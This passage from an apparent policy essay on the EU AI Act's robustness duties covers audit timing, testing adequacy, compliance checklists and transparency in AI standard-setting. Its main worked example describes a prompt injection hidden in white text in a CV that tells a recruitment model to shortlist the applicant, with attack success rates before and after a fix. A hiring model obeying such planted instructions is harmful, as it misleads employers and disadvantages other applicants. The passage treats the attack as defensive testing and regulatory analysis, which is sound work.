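Because of the order of those deadlines, auditors may have a client for at least a month without an agreed standard to audit it against. They could use the time to learn how each company works and which records it keeps. But if the companies choose their auditors before anyone has settled what an audit must cover, they may choose the ones who ask for less. Gekker and colleagues' warning about the shortage of qualified people also applies, since six very large companies will be looking for auditors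 in the same few weeks.

### From a duty to a retest

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and recommends a shortlist. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so Article 15 will apply. An applicant could hide an instruction in her CV, in white letters on a white page, telling the model to recommend her. The fifth paragraph of Article 15 covers attempts like this by outsiders to change the system's output. The provider could record its work like this.

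| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| Duty | Article 15, fifth paragraph: resist outsiders' attempts to alter the output |
| Test objective | A planted instruction must not get an unqualified applicant shortlisted in more than 1% of attempts |
| Method | 40 invented CVs from unqualified applicants, each tried with ten planted instructions and once without any |
| Result | 36 of 400 attempts succeeded (9%), and none of the 40 plain CVs reached the shortlist |
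| Fix | The software deletes text that a human reader could not see |
| Retest | Of 200 new hidden instructions, none succeeded. Of 200 written in plain sight, five did (2.5%) |

Other parts of the Act support most of these steps. Article 9 requires the provider to test a high-risk system before selling it, against measures and thresholds set in advance. The provider must also keep technical documentation that includes test logs, as well as reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. TS 42119-2 is useful here because it covers how to design tests and how to write them up.

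The retest is the step the provider could most easily get wrong. The provider's testers knew that the fix removed only invisible text, so they put half of the new instructions where a recruiter could read them, for example among the applicant's hobbies. Resending the original CVs might not have revealed the remaining weakness. Article 15 requires consistent performance over the system's life and measures to "resolve" attacks. It does not expressly require a retest, but it is hard to see how a provider could show that it met either requirement without one.

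If the attempts were independent, five successes in 200 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 6%, so the system has almost certainly missed its 1% limit for visible instructions. The result for hidden instructions is inconclusive, because 200 attempts without a success rule out only rates above 1.5%. The provider now needs a second fix, perhaps a separate model that reads each CV and passes on only dates, employers and qualifications in fixed fields.

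Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to tell customers what level of robustness and cybersecurity they have tested for. A careful employer buying the software could ask for the success rate, the number of attempts and the version tested, and refuse to accept "tested in line with the AI Act" as an answer.

### How much testing is adequate?

The provider in this example chose the 1% limit itself. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of security and systems that are "as resilient as possible" to faults. Article 55 requires "adequate" protection and "state of the art" methods. Neither article specifies a number of attempts, a success rate, a length of time or how skilled the testers must be. The ISO/IEC approach lets each organisation decide how much to test based on its view of its risks, and NIST lets it decide based on its risk tolerance.

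Legislators have good reasons not to set a numerical limit. A limit that suits a system for sorting CVs would be far too lax for one that controls an insulin pump, and attacks change faster than laws. Naming a public benchmark in law can also do harm, because providers would train their models for it. This is a practical concern, since Article 15 of the EU AI Act tells the Commission to encourage new benchmarks and measurement methods.

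But the vague wording makes weak testing hard to challenge. One provider might replay 400 old attacks, while another pays skilled people to attack its defences for a month. Both could write that they had conducted and documented adversarial testing. The words "state of the art" give a regulator some grounds to object to the first provider's testing. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break defences that had looked almost perfect against fixed attacks, so a test without adaptive attacks is difficult to describe as state of the art. Nobody has yet tried this argument in an enforcement case.

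Standards could specify the test procedure and still let providers choose their own limits for the results. A standard might require testers to use attackers who know the defence, report success rates per attempt and per goal, check the judge, and try new attacks after each repair. Buyers could then compare two systems, which the present wording hardly allows. Part 7 of the ISO/IEC series would be a natural place for these rules, and it is at an early stage, so testers still have time to argue for them.

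### Checklists

A common worry about compliance is that companies will produce the required documents but forget their purpose. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, shows how this could happen. It breaks the article down into yes-or-no questions, one of which is whether the company has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. The provider of the recruitment software could answer yes after its first test, in which 9% of the attacks succeeded, even if it never fixed anything.

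A list like the institute's is a reasonable first step for a small company that has no tests. Feffer and colleagues found that some companies disclosed little about who had tested what, and a duty to keep records would address part of that problem. Records also let outsiders catch poor work without relying on the company's word. An auditor who has the log can see that all 400 attacks came from one template, and a regulator can ask who decided to launch after reading the result.

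An auditor could probably address the worry by testing the record. They could rerun 20 of the recruitment provider's attacks, picked at random, and then write ten new ones. This would take perhaps two days and would expose an invented report or a fix that blocks only old wordings. Checking only that a signed report exists takes a minute but would miss both problems.

### Who sets the measures?

The other main criticism is that companies assess their own systems. Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that providers, rather than regulators, are increasingly setting the standards for judging their own systems. The AI Act offers some support for this argument. The provider of recruitment software chooses its limits and assesses its own conformity without an outside body, as providers of most Annex III systems may. Signatories of the Code of Practice decide which risks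 they would accept. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three non-profits complain that the most demanding duties for frontier models depend on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including reported computing power and evaluation results.

The Commission's new powers partly address this concern, since it can now evaluate a general-purpose model without relying on the provider's figures. However, it may not have enough skilled staff to do so often. The companies also have knowledge that regulators lack. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped to write the study that broke twelve defences, which suggests that the industry does not want only easy tests. But individual researchers do not necessarily speak for their employers in a standards committee.

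It is difficult to find out who takes part in Europe's AI standards bodies. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes these bodies as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that all participants must respect a code of conduct that includes transparency. The group also alleged that consultancies the Commission had hired to support work on the Code of Practice had conflicts of interest, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

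In July 2025, the group took its complaint about standards to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group wanted the committee to publish its minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations. It had already asked the Commission for the affiliations, but officials replied that they held no documents showing them.

The Commission defended itself to the Ombudsman by saying that it supervises the process but does not write the standards. Seven of its officials observe the committee but do not draft standards or vote. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months, including on how they have involved small companies and civil society. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can object to it, and the Commission can withdraw the citation.

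These controls constrain the finished text but are weaker on material removed during drafting. If a committee drops a demanding test from an early draft, the final version may still satisfy the law's general wording, and the Commission says it has no power to interfere with technical content once a standard meets the legal requirements. The public would not know what the committee had dropped, although an observer at its meetings would.

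In an April 2026 letter about the *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the EU's highest court had found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The court had not ruled on access to agendas, minutes or participant lists. Anjinho closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration by the Commission. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had nevertheless asked for more openness from the organisations that write the standards.

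If the committee published its minutes, an outside researcher could see whether it had considered requiring adaptive attacks, and who had argued against the requirement. Publishing them would not change who can afford to send an engineer to meetings for several years.
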